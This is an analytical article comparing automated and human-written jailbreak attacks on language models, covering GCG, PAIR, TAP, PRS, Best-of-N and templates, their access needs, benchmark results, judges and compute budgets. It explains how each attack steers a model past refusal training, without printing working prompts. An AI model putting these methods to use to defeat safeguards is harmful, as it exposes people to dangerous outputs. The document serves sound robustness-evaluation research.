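# Comparing gradient-optimized, attacker-model and human-written jailbreaks under matched budgets

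## The attacks being compared and the claim about access

Developers of large language models train them to refuse requests for harmful material, such as help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. ChatGPT users found the early ones by hand. Researchers have since written programs that find jailbreaks automatically, mainly to measure how well safety training holds up, which requires comparing attacks. The attacks differ greatly in the information about the model they require and the resources they use.

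Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark with a leaderboard of attacks, write the attacker's task as a search problem. Given a harmful request $G$ and a target model, the attacker looks for a prompt $P$ such that

$$\text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P),\,G) = \text{True}.$$

Here $\text{LLM}(P)$ is the target's reply, and the judge is whatever decides whether the reply gives what $G$ asked for. The formula allows any $P$, including a story, a piece of code or a string of nonsense. In practice, attackers are limited by how much of the target they can see and by how much computation or how many attempts they can use.

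### Three levels of access

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would change the output. With log-probability access, the attacker doesn't have the weights but can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens (the word fragments that make up its input and output). With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and read replies. Nasr and colleagues treat log-probability access as a kind of black-box access, while *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls it gray-box.

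Each level of access includes the weaker ones, so an attacker who has the weights can also read off probabilities and sample replies. A comparison may therefore grant more access than an attack uses. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) allows every attacker white-box access, although only one of the attacks it tests needs it. An attacker can't compute gradients on a closed model, and the usual workaround is a transfer attack, which optimizes a prompt on an open model and then tries it on the closed one.

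An attacker with a model's weights can use gradients to search for better prompts, but can also write the first words of the model's reply or fine-tune the model to stop refusing. Boreiko and colleagues rule out prewritten replies, and all the attacks described below change only the prompt. The question about access is therefore only whether gradients help an attacker write a prompt.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

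*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the standard white-box attack. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, typically 20 tokens long, which it improves by changing one token at a time.

A gradient needs a number to act on, and harmfulness is not a number. Zou and colleagues use a proxy, the probability that the reply opens with a phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. A model that has begun to comply will usually carry on. Write $x_{1:n}$ for the tokens of the prompt, suffix included, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ for the $H$ tokens of the desired opening. The loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

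$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\left(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\right).$$

A lower loss means the model is more likely to produce the opening. Zou and colleagues considered targeting a complete harmful answer instead, but a request has many possible answers, and targeting a fixed one would make the suffix specific to a single request. Targeting only one agreeing token would be too loose, because a suffix could replace the request with a harmless one and the model would agree to that.

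Each step of GCG then goes as follows.

1. A forward and a backward pass through the target give the gradient of the loss at every suffix position. The gradient has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, and the entry estimates how much the loss would fall if that token took the position.
2. At each position GCG keeps the $k$ replacements with the best estimates.
3. From these lists it draws a batch of $B$ candidates at random, each with one token changed.
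4. A forward pass on each candidate gives its exact loss. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token changes. A 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 30,000 to 150,000 tokens allow between 600,000 and 3 million single-token changes. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) runs a version of GCG that uses the gradient to cut these to 5,120, or 256 for each position, and then tests 128 of them. GCG has to check these candidates exactly because the gradient gives only a linear approximation of each change's effect. According to Zou and colleagues, the exact checks are by far the largest part of the computation.

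In a common setting of 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, GCG evaluates 256,000 prompts for one request. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, count each of these as a query. But if a target call means a generated reply, none of them is a target call, because GCG computes the loss from a single pass over the prompt and the desired opening. Zou and colleagues also describe a universal version, which sums the losses over several requests and models to produce one suffix for all of them. The computation is then spread over every request the suffix is later used on.

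### Attacker models: PAIR and TAP

Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which a second language model, the attacker, writes the prompts in a four-part loop. The attacker's instructions contain the harmful objective, some worked examples, and one of three approaches to persuasion: an appeal to logic, the endorsement of an authority, or role-play.

1. The attacker writes a candidate prompt, together with a short assessment of how it improves on the previous one.
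2. The target receives the prompt and replies.
3. The judge reads prompt and reply and returns 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a failure.
4. After a 0, the prompt, the reply and the verdict go back into the attacker's conversation, and the attacker writes a new prompt.

Only the attacker has a memory of earlier rounds, because the target receives each prompt in a new conversation. Each round uses one reply from the attacker, one reply from the target, and one verdict from the judge.

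PAIR runs $N$ such conversations in parallel, each for at most $K$ rounds. The recommended setting of $N = 30$ and $K = 3$ makes the search broad and shallow, and caps it at 90 target calls. In a full run, 30 of those calls go to first drafts written without feedback, so PAIR may do less iterative refinement than its name suggests.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turns this chain into a tree, a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker writes several variations of every surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards the ones it rates unlikely to work before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers. If none is a jailbreak, the prompts whose answers scored highest go on to the next round. PAIR corresponds to a single branch of this tree with no pruning.

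Pruning reduces the number of target calls but requires more computation by other models. When Mehrotra and colleagues turned it off, TAP needed nearly twice as many target calls for a similar success rate. A budget that counts only target calls leaves out the evaluator's computation, and pruning may or may not be worthwhile when all computation is counted.

### Templates, random search and Best-of-N

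In a template attack, the attacker inserts the harmful request into a wrapper that somebody wrote in advance, and does no searching while the attack runs. The wrapper may present the request as fiction, a role for the model to play, a programming task or a text in cipher. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) repeats an earlier explanation that such wrappers work either by bringing the model's capabilities into conflict with its safety goals or by moving the request into a domain that the safety training did not cover.

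Each attempt with a human-written template uses one target call, and a fixed set of templates soon runs out. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) try each template once, so an attack with eight templates gains nothing from a ninth call. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead draw one of eight at random at every step. Neither budget counts the human work of writing the templates or picking the good ones. In the PAIR paper, Chao and colleagues compare PAIR with the ten most successful templates from a public collection, and they concede that this choice strongly favors the templates.

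Prompt with random search (PRS) combines a template with a random search, and uses no gradients or attacker model. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a set of rules that steer the model towards an agreeing first word, tuned the rules one by one on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and adapted the template for some other targets. A 25-token suffix follows the request. At each iteration, the program changes a few neighboring tokens at a random place in the suffix, reads the log-probability of the agreeing first word, and keeps the change if it increases that probability. The search runs for up to 10,000 iterations, with up to ten restarts.

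Andriushchenko and colleagues often start the PRS search for a difficult request from a suffix that already worked on an easier one, which they call self-transfer. The later request then appears to need little searching, because part of the searching was done for the earlier one.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that tries random variations of a request. For each attempt, the program scrambles letters, changes capitals at random and garbles some characters, while keeping the request intelligible. It sends the result and has a judge assess the reply, stopping when a reply passes or the number of attempts reaches $N$, which was 10,000 in the main experiments on text. Each attempt is independent of the others, and the attack needs neither a template nor a score to optimize. Hughes and colleagues attribute its success to the variety that the changes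 add to the input rather than to any particular change.

| Attack | Least access needed | What changes between attempts | What guides the change | Work in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | White-box | Suffix tokens | Gradient, then exact loss | One backward pass and a batch of forward passes |
| PRS | Log-probability | Suffix tokens inside a template | Log-probability of an agreeing first word | One query for a log-probability |
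| PAIR | Black-box | The whole prompt | Reply and verdict | One attacker reply, one target call, one judge call |
| TAP | Black-box | The whole prompt, in several versions | Replies and evaluator's scores | Several attacker and evaluator calls, and a target call for each surviving prompt |
| Template | Black-box | Choice of wrapper, if there are several | Nothing | One target call |
| Best-of-N | Black-box | Random changes to letters | Nothing | One target call and one judge call |

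### Gradients and readability are separate matters

Jailbreak attacks can be classified by the attacker's access to the model, which determines whether the attack can use gradients, or by the kind of prompt they produce, which depends on whether they search over tokens or rewrite the request in natural language. Writers on jailbreaks often conflate these two distinctions. The PAIR paper divides jailbreaks into token-level and prompt-level ones and adds that most token-level attacks need white-box access. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025) goes further and associates white-box methods with irregular prompts and black-box methods with readable ones. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two better, allowing both readable and unreadable prompts at each level of access.

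If PAIR beats GCG in an experiment, the cause could be that gradients are of little use or that odd-looking suffixes are a poor way to attack a model. Adding PRS, which searches over tokens as GCG does but without gradients, helps separate these explanations, though not completely. In Boreiko and colleagues' notation, a GCG prompt is the request followed by a suffix, whereas a PRS prompt also has a template around both. If PRS beats GCG, the template may be the reason. A clean test of the gradient would keep GCG as it is and replace only the shortlist in its second step with a random one.

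Papers do not always give the same attack the same access label. AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to assemble readable prompts, counts as white-box in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* and as black-box in *Fair ASR*.

### What the claim says

The claim that attackers don't need access to the model's internals has three versions. The weakest is that black-box attacks are more efficient. The PAIR paper reports that PAIR needs over 250 times fewer queries than GCG. The middle version is that black-box attacks succeed as often, and the same paper calls PAIR's success rates "competitive". The strongest is that gradients add nothing at any budget. None of the authors cited here claims quite that much, but some come close. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who doubt in *Position* whether the field is making progress, call the optimization of discrete text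 "extremely inefficient and close to random search". Nasr and colleagues describe current gradient-based attacks as "still unreliable" and recommend working on the text directly.

The claim surprised researchers because the opposite had been true of attacks on image classifiers. Rando and colleagues recall that automated, gradient-based attacks on those classifiers outperformed people and consistently found the worst-case input. Text had already looked harder to attack before GCG appeared. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that existing text attacks missed working inputs that brute force could find, while altered pictures easily broke models that also accept images.

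Each form of the claim needs its own evidence. Whether the weak form holds depends on the unit used to measure the budget, since a PAIR "query" also uses an attacker model and a judge, while a GCG "query" involves no reply. The middle form means little unless the budget and the judge are specified. The strong form covers every budget, so a single fair test in which gradients help would refute it, and ties at small budgets can't prove it. It also can't mean that white-box access is a handicap, because an attacker who has the weights can still run PAIR.

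### Success rates, judges and what has to be equal

Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a standard collection of harmful requests with a common test procedure, define it as the share of test prompts whose replies a classifier accepts as the harmful behavior. Many attacks try several times, however. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a version for that case. With $n$ requests $q_i$, up to $K$ replies $y_{it}$ to each, and a judge $J$,

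$$\text{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K:\ J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right].$$

A request counts as a success if at least one reply is accepted. A model that refuses almost every time can therefore still have an ASR of 100% at large $K$, and a success rate reported without $J$ and $K$ is hard to interpret.

The judge may be a list of refusal phrases whose absence counts as success, a classifier trained for the purpose, a general language model with written criteria, or a person. These judges disagree, sometimes enough to reverse a ranking of attacks. PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N also use a judge during the attack, and stop when it marks a reply as a success. GCG and PRS instead use a log-probability to guide their search. If the judge wrongly marks a reply as a success, a PAIR run ends early, and the error counts as a success in the results if the same judge does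 the final scoring. Mazeika and colleagues found several earlier papers that scored a method on the same metric it had optimized.

They also counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier work, with little overlap in the attacks compared. Drawing on HarmBench, on Nguyen and colleagues, and on the earlier experiments that *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews, one can list what a comparison has to fix:

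- the harmful requests;
- the target model and its size, its system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) and its chat template (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's);
- how the target generates text, meaning the randomness of its sampling and the length of its replies; length alone moved ASR by up to 30% in Mazeika and colleagues' tests with string-matching judges;
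- the attacker model, for attacks that have one;
- the budget, the unit in which it is counted, and whether an attack stops at its first success;
- the judge, and which of several replies the judge gets to see;
- the internal settings of each attack.

The last item is easy to miss because an attack keeps its name when its settings change. In the PAIR paper, GCG tests up to 256,000 candidates per request and PAIR makes up to 90 target calls, which is about 2,800 candidates for each call. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the limits are 128,000 candidates (250 steps of 512) and nine calls, or about 14,000 candidates per call. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, they are 1,280 candidates (ten steps of 128) and ten calls, or 128 candidates per call.

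## What the first standardized comparisons found

The first comparisons of jailbreak attacks under common rules date from 2023 and 2024. Researchers used the same harmful requests, the same judge and the same way of generating replies for every attack, but ran each attack with the budget its inventors recommended. The results show how often each attack succeeds when run as designed, but not which attack makes the best use of a given amount of computation. Results from different comparisons also often conflict.

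### PAIR against GCG

Chao and colleagues published the PAIR paper in October 2023 and revised it in July 2024. For the revision, they ran PAIR and GCG on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench. The target models output the most likely token at each step, up to 150 tokens. They used Llama Guard, a classifier that flags unsafe text, as the judge because it rarely flags harmless replies. PAIR used the open model Mixtral as its attacker and had its usual 90 target calls per request, while GCG had its usual 256,000 candidates.

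GCG needs the target's weights, so it could be compared directly with PAIR on only two models. These were Vicuna-13B, an open chat model trained on conversations with commercial chatbots, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had hardened through several rounds of attacks by people. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests and GCG on 56%. On Llama-2 the figures were 4% and 2%, a difference of two requests, so only the Vicuna result supports PAIR's lead in success rate.

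PAIR could also attack closed models directly. It succeeded on 51% of requests with GPT-3.5, 48% with GPT-4 and 73% with Gemini Pro, but on 3% and 0% with two versions of Claude. Chao and colleagues also tested, on the same models, suffixes that GCG had optimized on Vicuna. These worked on 57% of requests with GPT-3.5, slightly more than PAIR's direct attack, but on 4% each with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro and none with Claude.

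The attacks differed much more in queries and running time. A successful PAIR attack on Vicuna took 10 queries on average, compared with 256,000 for GCG. The PAIR attack took 34 seconds and cost about three cents, while GCG needed 1.8 hours on an A100, a data-center graphics processor. GCG therefore took about 190 times as long, but the two times measure different things. PAIR's is the average time to a success, with both language models running on a provider's hardware, while GCG's is the length of a full run on one processor.

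The query figures also leave out failures. On Llama-2, Chao and colleagues report 56 queries per successful PAIR attack, but PAIR succeeded on only four of 100 requests. At 90 calls each, the 96 failures would add 8,640 calls. Including them raises the figure to about 2,200 calls per jailbreak. The same calculation for GCG gives 12.8 million candidates per jailbreak, so PAIR is still far more efficient by this measure.

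The paper's best-known figure, a more than 250-fold improvement over GCG, doesn't match its main results either. On Vicuna, those results show 256,000 queries for GCG and 10 for the paper's method, a ratio of 25,600. An appendix table lists 5,120 queries per success for GCG, and dividing that by the twenty queries in the paper's title gives 256. The figure seems to be left over from the paper's first version.

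The ten human-written templates in the PAIR paper came from Jailbreak Chat, a website where users shared jailbreaks. Their average success rate was 56% on Vicuna, 20% on GPT-3.5, 17% on Gemini, 3% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama-2 and Claude. Picking the best templates favors the human side, but averaging their results favors PAIR. PAIR succeeds on a request if any of its 90 attempts works, whereas the template figure is the average success rate of a single template, even though an attacker with ten templates would try them all.

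PAIR's success rate depended heavily on the attacker model. Against Vicuna, it was 88% with Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with Vicuna itself and 69% with GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training and its trouble with the required output format held it back. Role-play prompts accounted for 82 of the 88 successes with Mixtral. In a separate experiment testing the attacker's instructions, the default version of PAIR reached 93% against Vicuna, so a five-point difference between two attacks may mean little.

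### JailbreakBench reverses the order

All six people who wrote the PAIR paper also worked on JailbreakBench, which used the same 100 requests, the same 150-token replies and the same settings for PAIR and GCG. Chao and colleagues replaced Llama Guard with Llama-3-70B, a general language model given written criteria, and added PRS. The only human-written jailbreak they used was AIM, the most popular template on Jailbreak Chat. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries and tokens per request where the benchmark reports them.

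| Attack | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% (34 queries, 12,000 tokens) | 0% (88; 29,000) | 71% (30; 9,000) | 34% (51; 13,000) |
| GCG | 80% (256,000; 17 million) | 3% (256,000; 17 million) | 47%, transferred from Vicuna | 4%, transferred from Vicuna |
| AIM template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PRS | 89% (2; 3,000) | 90% (25; 20,000) | 93% (3; 3,000) | 78% (1,000; 515,000) |

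On Vicuna, PAIR led GCG by 32 points in the PAIR paper (88% to 56%) but trails it by 11 in JailbreakBench (69% to 80%). With 100 requests, luck could explain part of an 11-point lead, but not a 43-point swing. The change of judge is the only documented difference that could plausibly have caused the swing. Llama Guard, the judge in the PAIR paper, rejects many replies that people count as jailbreaks, which would explain why GCG scored higher under the new judge. PAIR may have scored lower because the PAIR paper used Llama Guard both to stop the search and to score the result, so replies it wrongly accepted counted as successes. JailbreakBench bars submitted attacks from using its final judge during the search.

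PRS had the best record overall and led by a wide margin on Llama-2, but its query counts are misleading. Chao and colleagues say they didn't count the queries used to develop the template or to find the suffix from which each search starts. The average of two queries on Vicuna means the prepared prompt usually worked almost at once.

The difference in budget also depends on whether it is measured in queries or tokens. On Vicuna, GCG used about 7,500 times as many queries as PAIR but only about 1,400 times as many tokens, because a GCG query is a short prompt without a full reply.

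Chao and colleagues also replayed the successful prompts against a filter that blocks improbable text. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate dropped from 80% to 3%, while PAIR's stayed at 69%. PRS fell only from 89% to 88%, although its prompts also contain a nonsensical suffix. Presumably the long readable template around the suffix makes the whole prompt more probable. None of the attacks was adapted to the filter, so these figures are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve against it.

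### HarmBench and the missing overall winner

Mazeika and colleagues ran a much larger comparison for HarmBench, with 18 methods and 33 models and defenses. The methods include several variants of GCG, some attacks on models that accept images, and the plain request with no attack. The text part has 400 requests, of which half are short "standard" requests like those in earlier collections, a quarter come with a supporting document, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text. The target models gave deterministic replies of up to 512 tokens. The judge for everything except copyright was a Llama-2-13B model trained for this purpose, which counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even if the attempt contains errors.

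Each attack again ran on its own budget. A GCG run took about 20 minutes on an A100 for a model with 7 billion parameters. To save money, Mazeika and colleagues replaced the closed models that some attacks use as helpers with Mixtral, and they warn that this can weaken those attacks. Their two versions of TAP suggest how large the effect is. They ran TAP once with GPT-4 as both target and judge and reused the prompts on every other model. These prompts averaged 60% on standard requests, compared with 55% for TAP run directly on each target with Mixtral as its helper.

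The next table shows success rates on standard requests, in percent. It includes AutoDAN, whose search starts from handwritten jailbreaks, because AutoDAN shows most clearly how much results vary between targets. For the two closed models, the GCG figures come from suffixes optimized on four open models.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | Human templates | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
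| Llama-2-7B | 34.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 87.0 | 59.0 | 71.4 | 82.5 | 46.9 | 13.5 |
| Qwen-14B | 83.5 | 51.5 | 57.0 | 64.5 | 31.5 | 9.5 |
| Orca-2-7B | 56.0 | 69.5 | 74.5 | 97.5 | 51.9 | 41.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 90.5 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 97.5 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 55.8 | 41.0 | 46.7 | – | 2.7 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | 21.0 | 39.0 | 41.7 | – | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| Mean of 19 open models | 69.1 | 54.2 | 64.4 | 69.2 | 40.8 | 29.6 |

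The last row covers only the 19 models on which GCG ran directly. Mazeika and colleagues average over different sets of models for different attacks. They report 69.1% for GCG and 55.3% for TAP, but TAP's average includes the closed models, several of which resisted nearly every attack. On the same 19 models, the gap between GCG and TAP shrinks from about 14 points to 5, and AutoDAN matches GCG.

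Even so, the gradient-based attack did much better here than in the PAIR paper. GCG beat PAIR on 16 of the 19 models and TAP on 15. The exceptions were the two Orca models, a model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained to resist GCG, and, for TAP only, SOLAR. This is evidence against the idea that attacker models simply do better, but it doesn't settle whether gradients are worth the larger budget, because GCG's was by far the largest.

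Mazeika and colleagues conclude that no attack is effective against every model and no model withstands every attack. The table clearly supports the first claim. AutoDAN succeeded on 97.5% of requests with Orca-2-7B but only 0.5% with Llama-2-7B. The difference probably comes from AutoDAN's starting material, which is human-written templates. These worked about half the time on Orca but almost never on Llama-2, so AutoDAN had nothing useful to evolve there. GCG starts from a meaningless suffix and doesn't depend on whether the target has learned to recognize familiar jailbreaks.

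The second half holds for the open models but not for all the closed ones. On the full set of text requests, no attack had a success rate above 5% against Claude 2 or Claude 2.1. Nobody could run a white-box attack on those models, and Anthropic's interface added filters that the researchers couldn't switch off. The low rates may therefore reflect the attackers' limited access, or the filters, as much as the models' own training.

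An attack can do worse than a direct request. On Zephyr-7B, which had almost no safety training, direct requests succeeded 83% of the time and PAIR 70%. PAIR may have done worse because its rewritten prompts drew answers that no longer fit the original request, or because its helper model classified attempts as successful too soon. On the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, direct requests succeeded 35% of the time and human-written templates 2.7%. OpenAI may have trained that model to refuse prompts that resembled known templates.

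The human-template column needs the same caution as in the PAIR paper. The 0.1% on Llama-2 must be an average over several templates, because a single request out of 200 would be 0.5%. Somebody who tried every template on every request would do better, but we can't tell from these results by how much.

### Why GCG scores 2% or 34% on the same model

GCG's results on Llama-2-7B differ too much to be noise. It scored 2% in the PAIR paper and 3% in JailbreakBench, but 32.5% on HarmBench's full set of text requests and 34.5% on the standard requests alone. The PAIR paper's appendix also reports 54% for GCG on 50 requests from AdvBench, the collection that Zou and colleagues published with GCG.

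| Experiment | Requests | Judge | Reply length | GCG search | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR paper, main results | 100 from JailbreakBench | Llama Guard | 150 tokens | 500 steps of 512 | 2% | 4% |
| PAIR paper, appendix | 50 from AdvBench | Probably GPT-4 | Unclear | 5,120 queries per success | 54% | 10% |
| JailbreakBench | The same 100 | Llama-3-70B | 150 tokens | 500 steps of 512 | 3% | 0% |
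| HarmBench | 200 standard | Fine-tuned Llama-2-13B | 512 tokens | Partly rewritten code | 34.5% | 7.5% |

The appendix result is hard to use. Mazeika and colleagues, who surveyed earlier evaluations, list GPT-4 as the judge for the PAIR paper's AdvBench experiment, so the judge probably changed along with the requests. The query count of 5,120 is also ambiguous. It equals 256,000 divided by 50, which would fit a single suffix optimized for all 50 requests together, but it also equals ten steps of 512 candidates, which would be a very different attack.

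The choice of requests is the easiest difference to isolate. Chao and colleagues believe that GCG did worse in JailbreakBench than in earlier work mainly because the requests were harder and the judge was stricter. Their breakdown by source gives little support to the first reason. JailbreakBench took 18 of its requests from AdvBench and 27 from a competition set that HarmBench later absorbed, and the other 55 are original. GCG succeeded on three requests against Llama-2, one from each source. If it could jailbreak a third of HarmBench-style requests under these conditions, the chance of it succeeding on at most one of the 27 would be about 1 in 4,000. The 27 aren't a random sample, but no ordinary difference in difficulty looks large enough to explain the result. However, each collection also supplies the opening words that GCG tries to elicit, and different wording could make the search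 easier or harder.

The judge is harder to rule out. Replacing Llama Guard with Llama-3-70B raised GCG's success rate by 24 points on Vicuna but by only one point on Llama-2, so GCG almost always failed there by either judge's scoring. Nobody has reported running HarmBench's judge on the same Llama-2 replies. That judge counted none of Llama-2's replies to direct requests as successes, so it was not accepting refusals. It might still accept replies that begin to comply and then trail off, which GCG could well produce because it optimizes only for the reply's opening.

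Reply length could work in the same direction, because a 512-token reply has more room to become harmful than a 150-token one. No experiment isolates this effect for GCG on Llama-2 with these judges. HarmBench tested reply length, but it used string matching. A 150-token limit and a strict judge don't by themselves prevent high scores, since PRS reached 90% on Llama-2 under the same conditions in which GCG reached 3%.

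The system prompt is the most likely cause. Both the PAIR paper and JailbreakBench gave Llama-2 its original system prompt, a long paragraph telling the model to be safe and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. HarmBench's description of its Llama-2 targets mentions no system prompt. The original prompt should lower the initial probability that Llama-2 begins its response by agreeing, so GCG has to raise that probability further in its 500 steps. Llama-2 did seem cautious in JailbreakBench, where it refused more than 60% of 100 harmless requests on related topics, while Vicuna refused 9%.

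Vicuna also offers a rough check. Its system prompt asks only for helpful, detailed and polite answers, and GCG had similar success rates on it in both benchmarks, with 80% in JailbreakBench and 87% on HarmBench's standard requests. The benchmarks used different judges, reply lengths and GCG code for Vicuna, just as they did for Llama-2. If those differences caused the 30-point gap on Llama-2, we would expect a gap of more than 7 points on Vicuna, although GCG's high success rate on Vicuna leaves less room for one.

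The remaining difference is the GCG code. Mazeika and colleagues rewrote parts of it and stored intermediate results to make it faster. Their runs took 20 minutes each on a small model. That can't be compared directly with 1.8 hours on Vicuna-13B, but it doesn't suggest that GCG succeeded in HarmBench because it searched longer. To settle the matter, someone would have to run one version of GCG on Llama-2 with and without the system prompt, and score the replies with both judges.

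Whatever the cause, the 3% is a poor measure of how robust Llama-2 is, because PRS found working prompts for most of the same requests. The figure shows only how well GCG's form of attack worked at that budget. GCG can't add a persuasive template, and a 20-token suffix may not be enough to overcome a forceful system prompt.

### JailbreakRadar

A later comparison, *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), widens the range further. It tested 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 questions of its own and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. On Llama-2-7B, GCG still had the higher success rate, at 56%, but PAIR reached 48%, compared with between 0% and 10% in the earlier experiments.

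This study's numbers are hard to compare with the others because many of the 160 questions needed no jailbreak. When asked directly, Llama-3-8B, a successor to Llama-2, gave answers the judge accepted for 39% of the questions. GCG scored 51% on that model and PAIR scored 46%, only 12 and 7 points higher. In HarmBench, by contrast, Llama-2-7B complied with none of the standard requests when asked directly, so nearly all of an attack's score there was due to the attack.

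The other is the budget. Chu and colleagues noticed that papers use "step" for quite different amounts of work, and they tried to correct for it. They allowed attacks that use a helper model 50 changes to the prompt per question and gave GCG 500 of its own steps. They found that GCG's performance and efficiency at that setting were comparable to those of other methods. If they chose the setting partly for that reason, the near tie between GCG and PAIR is partly due to the design.

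PRS, which HarmBench did not include, again came first. On the five open models where both were tested, PRS averaged 85% and GCG 57%. The margin ranged from 49 points on ChatGLM3 to 7 on Llama-3.1, the newest of the five, so the advantage of a prepared template may not carry over well to models released after the template.

A result on a closed model may not hold for the same product at another time. The AIM template scored 0% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in JailbreakBench, where Chao and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had blocked it because it was so popular. In JailbreakRadar it scored 99% and 62%. JailbreakBench used versions from November 2023 and January 2024, while JailbreakRadar gives only the general names "gpt-3.5-turbo" and "gpt-4", which can refer to different versions. GCG's transferred suffixes may have been equally short-lived. Chao and colleagues report that the suffixes' success on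 GPT models fell to about 5% after they published them, probably because OpenAI had patched the models.

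## How the cost of an attack is counted

The early benchmarks let every attack run on its own budget and reported the resources used in queries, tokens, minutes or cents. To find out whether gradients are worth the resources they use, we need one unit for all the attacks. Choosing one is hard because the attacks use different resources. GCG uses nearly all of its budget to run a copy of the target, PAIR makes heavy use of other language models, and a template attack depends mostly on the effort of the person who wrote the template.

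### What each unit leaves out

The simplest unit is the iteration, one round of an attack's loop. One iteration of GCG may score 128 or 512 candidates, while one iteration of PAIR produces an attacker reply, a target reply and a verdict. Equal iteration counts therefore mean equal budgets only when both runs use the same attack and settings.

Target calls are better defined. He and colleagues count one call whenever an attack obtains a separately generated reply from the target. Refusals, blocked replies and replies from a warm-up phase all count, and ten replies from one batch count as ten. They tally calls to attacker models and judges separately. Counting calls doesn't account for their length, although He and colleagues allow ordinary models 1,024 tokens per reply and models that reason before answering 3,072. It also leaves out most of the work in GCG, which computes losses instead of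 collecting replies. An attacker could score 256,000 candidates on a private copy of the target and use only one target call, to test the finished suffix. He and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only black-box attacks.

Token counts reflect the length of the text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, counts the tokens of any helper models as well as the target's. But a token requires about ten times as much computation in a 70-billion-parameter model as in a 7-billion-parameter one, so token counts favor attacks that use large helpers.

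An attacker actually spends time and money, but the amounts depend on circumstances. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found that most neural network designs it tested used between 30% and 75% of a processor's peak speed, so the same amount of computation can take 2.5 times as long on the same processor. Prices depend on the provider and the date, and an attacker who already owns a processor pays mainly for electricity.

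### Counting floating-point operations

Floating-point operations, or FLOPs, are the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. A language model multiplies its inputs by its parameters and adds up the results, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. A forward pass through $N$ parameters over $L$ tokens therefore costs about

$$C_{\text{fwd}} \approx 2NL.$$

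Ehghaghi et al. and Boreiko et al. both use this rule, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the same factor of two for many common types of layer. Reading a token takes as much compute as writing one, provided the program stores its earlier results instead of recomputing them. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, $N$ should count only the parameters in use. Mixtral, PAIR's usual attacker, has about 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion for each token.

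The rule omits most of the work of attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller formula for the cost per token,

$$2N + 2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d_{\text{attn}},$$

where $n_{\text{layer}}$ is the number of layers, $n_{\text{ctx}}$ the length of the text and $d_{\text{attn}}$ the width of the attention layers. Vicuna-13B has 40 layers with a width of 5,120. The extra term adds 0.6% to its cost at 400 tokens and 6% at 4,000, so the simple rule is good enough for most jailbreak prompts.

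GCG also needs backward passes, which usually take about twice as much compute as forward passes because the computer has to work out how the loss depends on both the input and the weights of each layer. Epoch AI found backward-to-forward ratios between 1:1 and 3:1, with 2:1 typical of deep networks trained on large batches.

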